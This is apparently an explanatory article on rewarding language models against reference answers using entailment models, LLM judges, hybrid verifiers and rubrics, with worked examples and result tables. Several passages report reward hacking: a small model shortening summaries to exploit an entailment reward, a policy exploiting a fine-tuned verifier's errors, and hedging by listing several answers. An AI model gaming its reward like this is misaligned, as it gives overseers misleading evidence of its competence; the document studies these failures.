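An encoder may give "more dense" and "less dense" similar embeddings. An entailment model, by contrast, learns from sentence pairs that people have labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, and changing a single word can change the label.

An entailment model performs a task called natural language inference (NLI). It reads a premise and a hypothesis and outputs a probability for each of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is, contradiction means that it is false if the premise is true, and neutral means that the premise doesn't determine whether it is true or false. If the premise is "The balloon is rising", then "The balloon is moving" is entailment, "The balloon is sinking" is contradiction and "The balloon is red" is neutral.

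### Why direction matters

Entailment in one direction does not show that two answers say the same thing. A response that entails the reference answer contains everything the reference says but may add false claims, while a response that the reference entails adds nothing unsupported but may leave out most of the answer.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. They wanted to measure how unsure a language model is, by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. A reward can apply the same test to a response *r* and a reference *g*, for instance by taking the smaller of the two probabilities:

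$$s(r, g) = \min\big\{P(r \Rightarrow g),\; P(g \Rightarrow r)\big\}$$

This score is high only if entailment is likely in both directions. An average would give about half credit when entailment holds in only one direction, whether the response is incomplete or contains an invented claim. The entries in the table come from reasoning about the content of the balloon answers, including a fifth answer that repeats the reference and adds a false sentence.

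| Response | Does the reference entail it? | Does it entail the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | Yes, with some physics | Yes, with some physics |
| B (wrong) | No (contradiction) | No (contradiction) |
| C (incomplete) | Yes | No (neutral) |
| D (empty) | No (neutral) | No (neutral) |
| Reference plus "Helium is also flammable" | No (neutral) | Yes |

A good entailment model should reject B, which every overlap measure ranked first. A is harder to judge. Inferring A from the reference requires knowing that the buoyant force equals the weight of the displaced air. Inferring the reference from A also requires recognizing that, because the balloon's skin is denser than air, the balloon can weigh less than the air it displaces only if the helium is less dense than air. A model that considers only what the two sentences state would label A neutral, and the two-way score would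 then reject all five answers. In that case, a binary reward with a threshold would be safer than a soft one, because GRPO would magnify the small differences between five scores near zero.

### Short answers and strict verdicts

Entailment holds between statements, and short answers often aren't statements. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris." does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" on its own, but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" So they put the question in front of each answer, join the two with a separator and give the text to DeBERTa-large, a small NLI model, once in each order. For the same reason, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) adds the question before computing embeddings.

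Kuhn and colleagues checked the method against 300 generated answers they had labeled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. Comparing two answers took much less time than generating a single token with the language models they studied. That speed is useful for training, but these are mostly short factual answers, so the accuracy may not carry over to explanations.

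Two-way entailment is more likely to fail when answers are longer. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows that small changes in phrasing or an additional correct detail can make it fail, and proposes cosine similarity as a less strict alternative. As a reward, two-way entailment would penalize a true addition as well as a false one, because the reference entails neither. Neither approach clearly matches human groupings of answers better. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), an NLI model, a language model asked about entailment and a clustering of embeddings all came fairly close to a human's groups, and none did best on every measure.

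Developers could require only that the response entail the reference, which would allow responses to include correct additions. But a policy could then hedge by giving several answers, as it can with token F1. "It is Sweden. It is Norway." entails both "It is Sweden" and "It is Norway", so it would pass if either were the reference.

### Entailment as a correction for overlap

Researchers used entailment in rewards well before the current reasoning models. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, trained a model to describe short videos. They started with CIDEr, which scores a caption by the phrases it shares with 20 to 40 human captions of the same video. For a video with the human caption "a man and a woman is swimming in the pool", the model produced "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool". This caption scored 192.5 on CIDEr, but the probability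 of entailment was only 0.02.

They subtracted a penalty λ when the entailment probability fell below a threshold β:

$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if } \text{Ent} < \beta \\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ent is the highest probability with which any of the human captions entails the generated one. Testing entailment in this direction catches the whale caption but accepts a vague one, so the CIDEr part has to reward detail. The penalty applied when Ent was below 0.33. On the main dataset, it was about 45 points, roughly the model's average score before reinforcement learning. The whale caption would still earn 147.5, so the penalty reduces the reward for a badly wrong caption but doesn't remove it.

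The penalty helped a little. People compared 250 pairs of captions for relevance to the video. They preferred the model trained with the penalty in 18.4% of cases and the one trained on CIDEr alone in 11.6%, and saw no difference in the other 70%. A model trained on BLEU with the same penalty did worse with human raters than one trained without reinforcement learning.

### Summaries that say less

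Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, made entailment the main reward. They trained T5 models to summarize BBC articles, with the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, so the reward needed no reference summary. For a whole summary, it comes to

$$r = (1 - \alpha)\,\log P(\text{article} \Rightarrow \text{summary}) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}$$

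where π is the probability that the current policy assigns to the summary and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. The second term keeps the policy close to a model that already writes good summaries. The table shows results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters. The two trained versions also used different sampling temperatures.

| Measure | Starting model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
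|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Human raters found the summaries supported by the article twice as often as before. A one-way reward could lead the policy to copy the article or say as little as possible, since a shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The summaries did get shorter and used more of the article's words, but they did not copy long passages, and raters thought they conveyed the important information more often.

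Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime for which two people were arrested. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward by shortening its summaries to about half the length of the references. In reasoning tasks, a reward that checks only whether the reference entails the response would also fail to penalize missing detail, so it would accept both "Helium is lighter" and a full explanation.

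The reward model also accepted far more summaries than people did. Part of the gap arose because raters were instructed to answer "no" for any slight deviation. But of 39 summaries that raters judged unsupported, 28 contained small additions such as a name, a number or a job title, and the reward model had accepted most of these. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, though the article never mentioned his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model relied on facts it had learned in training. It would need such background knowledge to accept the balloon paraphrase, so making a model stricter about unstated facts may also make it worse at recognizing paraphrases.

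### Two-way entailment in recent rewards

No study appears to have trained a policy on reasoning tasks with two-way entailment as the only reward. Recent work combines entailment with other signals, which makes its contribution hard to measure.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, use it to reward useful searches. Their model samples several answers without the retrieved documents and several more with them. An NLI model groups the answers by two-way entailment, given the question, and identifies the group *c*\* that matches the reference. The reward for the search is

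$$r = \log p(c^* \mid \text{with documents}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{without})$$

If the documents raise the probability of the correct group from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If they lower it to 0.1, the reward is −0.7. The final answer still gets a separate exact-match reward. Hu and colleagues considered rewarding any reduction in uncertainty, but that can reward the model for becoming confident in a wrong answer. They report average gains of up to 5.4% over other search-based methods.

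Grouping can also spread the NLI model's errors. The method puts two answers in the same group if a chain of pairs that the model judges equivalent connects them, even if the model would judge those two answers different. If the model mistakenly matches one wrong answer to an answer in the correct group, a whole cluster of wrong answers can therefore be rewarded.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, compare responses with references directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on photo captions, geometry problems and chest X-ray reports. The score adds up the cosine similarity of embeddings *S*<sub>s</sub>, a two-way entailment score *S*<sub>f</sub> and the F1 of named entities *S*<sub>e</sub>. With the published weights, it is

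$$S = 0.60\,S_s + 0.28\,S_f + 0.12\,S_e$$

The reward is +1 if *S* exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise, and the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during training. If each part lies between 0 and 1, a response with no entailment can reach 0.72, enough to pass at first but not later. A response with perfect entailment and entity scores needs a cosine similarity above 0.5 at the start and above 0.67 at the end, so a correct paraphrase can fail because its embedding similarity is too low. The simplified encoder used earlier for the balloon answers gave A a similarity of 0.46 and B 0.95. Even if A gets full marks for entailment and B none, and both get full marks for entities, A scores 0.68, slightly below B's 0.69.

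The published ablation keeps the reward unchanged and removes parts of the training schedule. Under the full schedule, the policy sees most of the reference answer early in training and has to generate only the rest. The results include runs with the mixed reward but without this schedule. The table reports BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap with the references.

| Dataset | Starting model | Mixed reward | Mixed reward and schedule |
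|---|---|---|---|
| Photo captions | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.748 |
| Geometry | 0.386 | 0.409 | 0.600 |
| X-ray reports | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.334 |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the schedule. Yan, Yang and colleagues also varied the weights, but they chose the best ones using a combination of overlap measures. This favors weights that make responses look like the references, and it doesn't directly show which weights identify correct answers.

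### Checking each step

Entailment can also test whether each step of an argument follows from the earlier ones. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines a rule-based reward for the answer with a reward for steps that agree with evidence. It treats filler such as "Wait" as neutral, because it contains no claim that evidence could support. *Natural Logic at the Core* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) rewards models for building trees of statements in which each conclusion follows from the statements below it.

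*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the NLI model with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model first translates each step into formal logic. The step scores 1 if Isabelle confirms the inference and 0 if it does not. If the translation is ungrammatical, the score is the average probability that the language model assigned to the words of the step. A second score uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the premises used in the step resemble those in the question. The average over all steps counts as much as the correctness of the final answer.

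Ordinary sentences leave out too much for a proof checker like Isabelle. It can't infer "A man is public speaking" from "A man gives a speech" without a rule connecting the two. The researchers had the language model add these missing assumptions, which raised the share of grammatical translations from 13.5% to 39.5%. When the model also revised the assumptions in response to Isabelle's error messages, that share rose to 72.6%, and the share of confirmed inferences rose to 50.8%. But in the speech example, the revised assumption is that a man who gives a speech is public speaking, which is the inference itself. Isabelle checks that the conclusion follows from the premises and the added assumptions, but it doesn't check whether the assumptions are true.

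Because these checks are slow, Xu, Fei and colleagues ran them before training instead of during reinforcement learning. They scored eight responses to each of about 6,000 questions, then trained models to imitate the best response and to prefer it to the worst. They used three other scores to build training data for Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, and tested each resulting model on eight sets of logic and inference questions.

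| Score used to select training data | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.1% |
| Language model as judge | 62.4% |
| Model's own confidence | 64.2% |
| Reward model for reasoning steps | 67.3% |
| LogicReward | 68.9% |

These figures are simple averages of the eight published accuracies. The paper's own averages show a wider lead over the reward model, 71.4% to 66.0%, but don't match its individual results. Each test had at most 300 questions, so a lead of 1.6 points could be chance. The evidence about the reasoning is somewhat stronger. The researchers inspected 100 correct answers from each of three models and found sound reasoning in 68% of those from a model trained with LogicReward, compared with 57% for Qwen3-8B and 43% for DeepSeek-R1-8B.

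A valid step may still be useless. Every statement entails itself, so a policy could earn rewards by repeating what is already established. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) addresses this with a solver, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. A step counts as novel only if it is valid, consistent with the reasoning so far and not already implied by earlier accepted steps. Compared with the strongest baseline that rewarded only final answers, this improved accuracy across four models by up to 15.4 points on logic-grid puzzles and up to 11.4 points on law-school admission questions. The constraints in both kinds of problem translate well into formal logic, but few everyday explanations do.

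## How does a language model judge an answer against a reference?

A language model can grade an explanation in everyday language as written. To use one as a judge, developers put the question, the reference answer and the response into a prompt. The model outputs a verdict, and a few lines of code convert it into a reward. Gupta and Joshi distinguish prompted judges, which are general-purpose models following instructions, from verifiers trained for the task.

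### One grading call

Su and colleagues publish their full grading prompt. It contains the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response, so the policy must put its answer there, and its earlier reasoning cannot affect the verdict. The judge must output only YES or NO, and must choose NO for anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. For the balloon question, this instruction rules out the incomplete answer C, "Helium is lighter". The prompt also requires the two answers to "match exactly", so whether the judge accepts the correct paraphrase A depends on how literally it interprets those words.

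The question can supply context that the two answers lack. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example where the reference answer is "x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t" and the response is "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t". These are equivalent if the question asks for the equation of a line. A rule-based verifier rejected the response, but their trained verifier accepted it. However, a judge that sees the question may start solving the problem instead of comparing the answers, so Huang and colleagues left the question out for untrained judges.

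Huang and colleagues have the judge write its verdict as a 1 or a 0 in a LaTeX box, so a program can find it after any amount of written reasoning.

A judge can also give a score. *UniDoc* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about long illustrated documents. Its judge expands the reference and the response into full sentences, compares them and gives a score from 0 to 1. Numerical answers score either 0 or 1, while text answers can get partial credit. An answer without a box loses 0.3, so GRPO treats a perfect unboxed answer the same as a boxed answer that the judge scores at 0.7.

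### From a verdict to a soft reward

Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) used the probability of "Yes" as a score for solutions to mathematics problems, without a reference answer. Su and colleagues apply the same idea to comparisons with a reference:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

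Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to YES, 0.2 to NO and 0.2 to all other tokens. A binary reward is 1 if the judge outputs YES and 0 otherwise, so the same answer can earn different rewards if it is judged more than once. The soft reward is always 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If YES and NO both have zero probability, Su and colleagues set the reward to zero.

The division keeps an answer from earning more after a NO than after a YES. In an earlier version of the paper, Su and colleagues used P(yes) as the reward after a YES and 1 − P(no) after a NO, so the answer in this example would have earned 0.6 after a YES and 0.8 after a NO.

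A judge that writes out its reasoning first has usually reached a conclusion before it gives a verdict, so the probability of the verdict token may be a poor measure of its uncertainty. Developers can sample several complete verdicts and combine them, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) does for each item on a checklist. If six of eight verdicts are favorable, their average is 0.75, but sampling them takes eight times as many calls as getting a single verdict.

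### A small judge trained by a large one

Su and colleagues tested these rewards on subjects where rule-based grading works badly. Their main dataset, ExamQA, contains 638,000 college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and civil engineering. The questions were originally multiple choice and in Chinese. The researchers removed the wrong options and had GPT-4o-mini translate the rest into English, which left free-text reference answers of about four words, such as "Self-awareness guidance".

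Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct served as a judge, and a smaller model was trained to imitate it. The examples came from training Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 questions while the larger model graded four responses to each. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the resulting 160,000 verdicts produced the smaller judge, RM-7B. Because the responses came from a model still in training, they included the kinds of formatting errors that a judge will encounter in later runs.

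For the main experiment, they trained new copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 other questions, using GRPO and two related algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. REINFORCE weights each update by the reward itself, while RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 test questions.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
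|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, binary | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, binary | 26.6% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, soft | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| RM-7B, binary | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

With every algorithm, training with either judge led to higher scores than training with the rule, and RM-7B did about as well as or better than the model it imitated. The untrained policy scored 15.0%. Without training on these questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 22.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 21.7%.

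Part of the lead over these larger models probably comes from learning the form of the expected answers rather than from better reasoning. A 7B model trained to imitate the short reference answers, with no reasoning, scored 23.1%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test answers, so a policy trained on its verdicts, or on those of RM-7B, may have learned that model's preferences along with the subject matter.

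RM-7B's advantage over the rule was smaller on standard benchmarks not used in training. With RLOO, the policy trained on RM-7B's soft scores averaged 50.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for the rule-trained policy. On three general benchmarks, it averaged 34.0%, compared with 31.7%. When Su and colleagues trained and tested on two datasets with longer answers, taken from websites or written by language models, RM-7B's advantage grew to between 7.6 and 16.2 points.

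The gap also grew with the amount of training data:

| Training questions | Rule | RM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 80,000 | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

Su and colleagues say the decline happened because rules cannot handle varied answers. That would explain slow learning, but a fall almost to the untrained level suggests that the policy adapted to the rule in a harmful way. The published paper describes the rule as an exact match on the final answer, while the earlier version describes it as a check that the answer contains the reference, which would reward long answers that list several possibilities. Neither version tests whether such adaptation caused the fall.

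### When soft scores help

On ExamQA, soft scores raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 points over binary verdicts from the same judge. On school mathematics, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +0.8 points. One likely reason is that the judge's scores for mathematics were already nearly binary. Of 3,000 scores that RM-7B gave during training on MATH, 91% were either below 0.1 or at least 0.9. Free-text answers leave more room for doubt and partial correctness.

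A soft reward can do worse than a binary one. In the earlier version, Su and colleagues also tried Jaccard overlap as a soft reward on school mathematics. The policy trained with it scored 41.7%, below both the 57.2% reached with the binary rule and the 43.4% scored before training.

Soft scores also require a judge whose probabilities are informative. When Su and colleagues used soft scores from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without training it as a judge, the policy's accuracy on ExamQA fell from 15.0% to 10.9% with REINFORCE and to 0.3% with RLOO. They suggest that small judges assign correct answers too low a probability, even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right. But uniformly low scores would only weaken the signal, not reduce accuracy, so the judge probably also gave some wrong answers higher scores than correct ones. With GRPO, which removes differences in the overall level and spread of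 the scores, the same judge produced a policy that scored 27.1%, about the same as with the 72B judge.

RM-7B was also much less reliable for a policy from another model family. When DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on school mathematics with RLOO, it scored 49.3% with the rule, 40.6% with RM-7B's soft scores and 23.1% with RM-7B's binary verdicts. With binary verdicts from the 72B judge, it scored 49.7%. These results suggest that RM-7B misjudged answers written in a different style from the Qwen policy's responses it was trained on, although Su and colleagues describe their trends as consistent across the two families.

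### Verdicts with and without written reasoning

RM-7B outputs its verdict directly, without writing out reasoning first. Su and colleagues call it generative because it is a language model predicting a token. Researchers more often call a verifier generative if it writes reasoning before the verdict, and discriminative if it outputs the verdict directly.

Ma and colleagues built a generative one, general-verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters. They wanted to train policies on 230,000 questions from subjects such as physics, finance and history, and considered Gemini 2.0 too expensive to grade every rollout. Instead, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Gemini's verdicts about answers that Gemini itself had generated. Given the question *q*, the reference *g* and a short answer *s* extracted from the response, the verifier writes its reasoning *c* and then a verdict *v* of true or false:

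$$(c, v) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, g, s)$$

Of the 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, general-verifier accepted 78.7%, while the rule-based Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. This comparison measures only recall, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%.

The large difference in recall had a modest effect on training. After 120 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with general-verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, compared with 58.1% when trained with the rule. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the model trained with general-verifier scored 1.5 points higher, a difference of three questions. However, the model trained with the rule stopped improving on MMLU-Pro at about step 60, while the other was still improving, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

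Ma and colleagues also penalize differences in length. A correct answer loses 0.05 of its reward for each unit of length by which it differs from the reference, up to 0.5. The policy therefore learns to write answers about as long as the reference, even though the verifier may accept a longer paraphrase.

Chen and colleagues took the discriminative approach with xVerify, which reads the whole response, so developers don't need a separate program to extract the answer. The team trained versions with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 43,000 examples. GPT-4o labeled each original example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed. To teach the verifier to recognize equivalent forms, the team rewrote mathematical answers in several ways and varied the sentences that announced the answer.

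The table compares accuracy on a test set similar to the training data and on questions from seven other datasets. People checked all the test labels.

| Judge | Similar data | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-33B | 51.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| xVerify, 32B | 97.4% | 96.6% |

Training a model to judge answers against a reference mattered far more than its size. JudgeLM, trained to rate the quality of responses, did very badly despite its 33 billion parameters. Having GPT-4o write out its reasoning made little difference to its accuracy but raised the cost of grading by 54%.

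Reasoning may be more useful when the comparison requires a calculation, such as recognizing that n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers only on mathematics answers that Math-Verify had failed to accept. The generative general-verifier had an average precision of 90% and a recall of 86%. The 3B version of xVerify is twice as large and had the same precision, but its recall was 78%. The two verifiers also had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the difference in recall. Huang and colleagues still recommend discriminative verifiers for training, because these accepted meaningless or manipulative text as correct much less often.

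### Rules first, then a model

A hybrid verifier first applies a rule and passes only the rejected answers to a model, as TinyV does. If the rule has a recall of *R* and the model accepts a share *m* of the correct answers that the rule rejects, the recall of the combination is

$$R_{\text{hybrid}} = R + (1 - R)\,m$$

On the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset, Math-Verify had a recall of 93.5%. Huang and colleagues added DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not trained as a verifier, which recovered half of the wrongly rejected answers. This raised recall to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. On its own, the small model accepted only 77% of the correct answers, because it overthought some easy comparisons that Math-Verify handles easily.

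Huang and colleagues then used hybrid verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The first two rows of the table show average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

| Training data | Model that rechecks | Before training | Rule only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 | general-verifier | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% |
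| General science | general-verifier | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% |

On DeepScaleR, the hybrid scored 2.3 points higher than the rule-only run but took 25.7% more training time. Training the rule-only run for longer did not close the gap. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, from 15.3% to 20.4%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

The 3.6-point gain on general science is consistent with Math-Verify's low recall there. But the gain amounts to seven questions out of 198, and general-verifier had an advantage because Ma and colleagues trained it on answers to questions from the same dataset.

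Rechecking answers with a more accurate model did not produce a better policy. On DeepScaleR, general-verifier recovered 80% of the wrongly rejected answers, compared with 50% for the untrained model, and had higher precision, yet the policy trained with it scored 57.0%. A verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned also had higher recall than the untrained model, but the policy learned to exploit its errors and scored only 55.6%.

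*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a rule to check whether an answer is correct and a model's soft scores to make finer distinctions, keeping those scores anchored to the rule's result.

### Running a judge during training

Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts per step in their experiments. If the rule accepts half of them, the model still has to judge the other 4,096. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, the model has to judge nearly all of them, so a hybrid saves the least work at that stage.

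The judge also takes up memory that the policy needs. Huang and colleagues trained on 32 H100 processors and moved the judge off them whenever it was idle. Other developers give the judge its own processors or run it on a separate server. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists this burden, the need for a strong judge, and the risk of reward hacking as reasons to avoid using a judge. It instead trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable.

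Judging also causes delay. GRPO needs every reward in a group before it can calculate an advantage, so one slow verdict delays the whole group. Generative verifiers are more likely to cause this because they may write hundreds of tokens about a single answer.

The reward depends on a particular model, prompt and sampling method. Su and colleagues' policy, trained with REINFORCE, did far worse with the untrained 7B judge than with the 72B one, even though both judges used the same prompt. If developers use a hosted model and its provider updates or withdraws it, they can't repeat the run with the same reward. Keeping a copy of an open model avoids this problem, but its verdicts can still vary. Huang and colleagues used random sampling to generate their reasoning models' verdicts, which reduced repetitive text but meant the same answer could pass once and fail the next time.

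Laboratories have used both trained and prompted judges. According to Su and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in 2025, trained a reference-based judge for mathematics alone on about 800,000 examples. RM-7B covers dozens of subjects and was trained on a fifth as many examples, although it could learn from the verdicts of an existing judge.

At Meta, Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The policies were trained on 248,000 synthetic problems to derive matrices, sets, piecewise functions and other complex answers. Their accuracy on such problems rose by 7 to 18 points, and the researchers report that a strong judge was crucial to this training.

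In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a smaller judge on responses from the policy it would grade, and had it compare several responses at a time. Training with this judge produced better policies than training with either a prompted GPT-OSS-120B or a judge trained on other models' responses. This result, along with RM-7B's success on Qwen policies and failure on DeepSeek-Math-7B, suggests that how closely a judge's training data resembles the policy's responses can matter more than the judge's size.

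## What can be rewarded when many different answers are acceptable?

Some correct answers are not paraphrases of the reference answer. For example, the reference might say that a helium balloon rises because it is less dense than air. Another answer might say that the air presses harder on the balloon's underside than on its top, and that the difference exceeds the balloon's weight. This explains the rise equally well, but a judge that tests for equivalence could reject it because it never mentions density. The problem is worse for longer answers, such as advice about chest pain, where two doctors can both be right but differ in order, emphasis and detail.

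Researchers have tried two kinds of reward for questions with many acceptable answers. One replaces the reference answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks. The other keeps the reference answer and grades the policy's reasoning by the probability the policy assigns to that answer after the reasoning.

### The weighted share of a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training question its own rubric. For each criterion *j*, the judge outputs *c<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

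$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A rubric reward with the single criterion "matches the reference answer" is the ordinary binary reward. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A response earns the weight for a pitfall by avoiding the error. The table applies these weights to a rubric for the balloon question.

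| Criterion | Weight | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (incomplete) | D (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the upward force exceeds the balloon's weight | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a correct cause, such as helium's low density or the air's pressure | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the force as buoyancy | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids false statements about density or forces | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
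| **Reward** | | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.59 | −0.48 | 0.00 | −1.11 |

The air pressure explanation would also earn 0.90, but only because whoever wrote the rubric thought of it and allowed for it in the second criterion. The empty answer earns 0.31 for containing no false statements, and the wrong answer earns more. In a group with only empty and wrong answers, GRPO would reinforce the wrong explanation.

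### Rubrics compared with ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from the reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In two comparison runs, the judge rated each response on a 1-to-10 Likert scale, either on its own or against the reference answer.

In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. Unlike the weighted share, this doesn't require choosing weights by hand. Its relative gains over ratings without a reference were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead over ratings with a reference was small.

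A second experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The table shows how policies trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions scored on 1,000 others. The second row compares rubrics that a model wrote with and without seeing the reference answer.

| Basis of the judge's rating | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Response alone | 23.9% | 31.7% |
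| Response and rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric written without the reference worked about as well as the reference, and using both worked best. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed ratings that used a reference, but the difference was 0.3 points. Rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%, slightly lower than with rubrics a model wrote from the reference.

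A reference answer doesn't guarantee a good rubric. In one published example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The model that wrote the rubric had to supply most of the seven criteria itself. One criterion rewards an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

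The details of the weighting mattered little. Removing the pitfalls left the HealthBench score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, while keeping only essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made little difference because models have trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they told the model writing the pitfalls to begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a penalty for not mentioning something has the same effect as a reward for including it.

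### Partial credit and pass or fail

A designer could also require a response to meet every criterion. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) calculated how this would affect GRPO. The study used 6,000 responses that Qwen3-14B had written during training, six for each of 1,000 steps, and converted the verdicts on their criteria into eight different rewards. A pass/fail reward gave zero to 99.65% of the responses, including one that had earned 92% of the available points. Only 21 responses passed, so in at least 979 of the 1,000 groups all six responses would have scored zero, leaving GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. A simple weighted share gave 62.2% of the responses a reward above zero.

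Nobody trained a policy on the pass/fail reward, so the calculation shows how rare the signal would be but doesn't show what a policy would learn from it. The judge's prompt may also have made zeros more common, because it labels each criterion the "correct answer" and has the judge decide whether the response's final answer matches it. A response can meet the criterion "mentions calling emergency services" without its final answer matching those words.

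Ahmadi and colleagues did train policies on four rewards that give partial credit. The table shows accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (after imitation training) | 36.2% |
| Weighted share, as in Gunjal and colleagues | 39.6% |
| Single rating with rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues | 41.2% |
| Share with a bonus for a perfect response | 49.8% |
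| Share with a bonus for longer rubrics | 50.2% |

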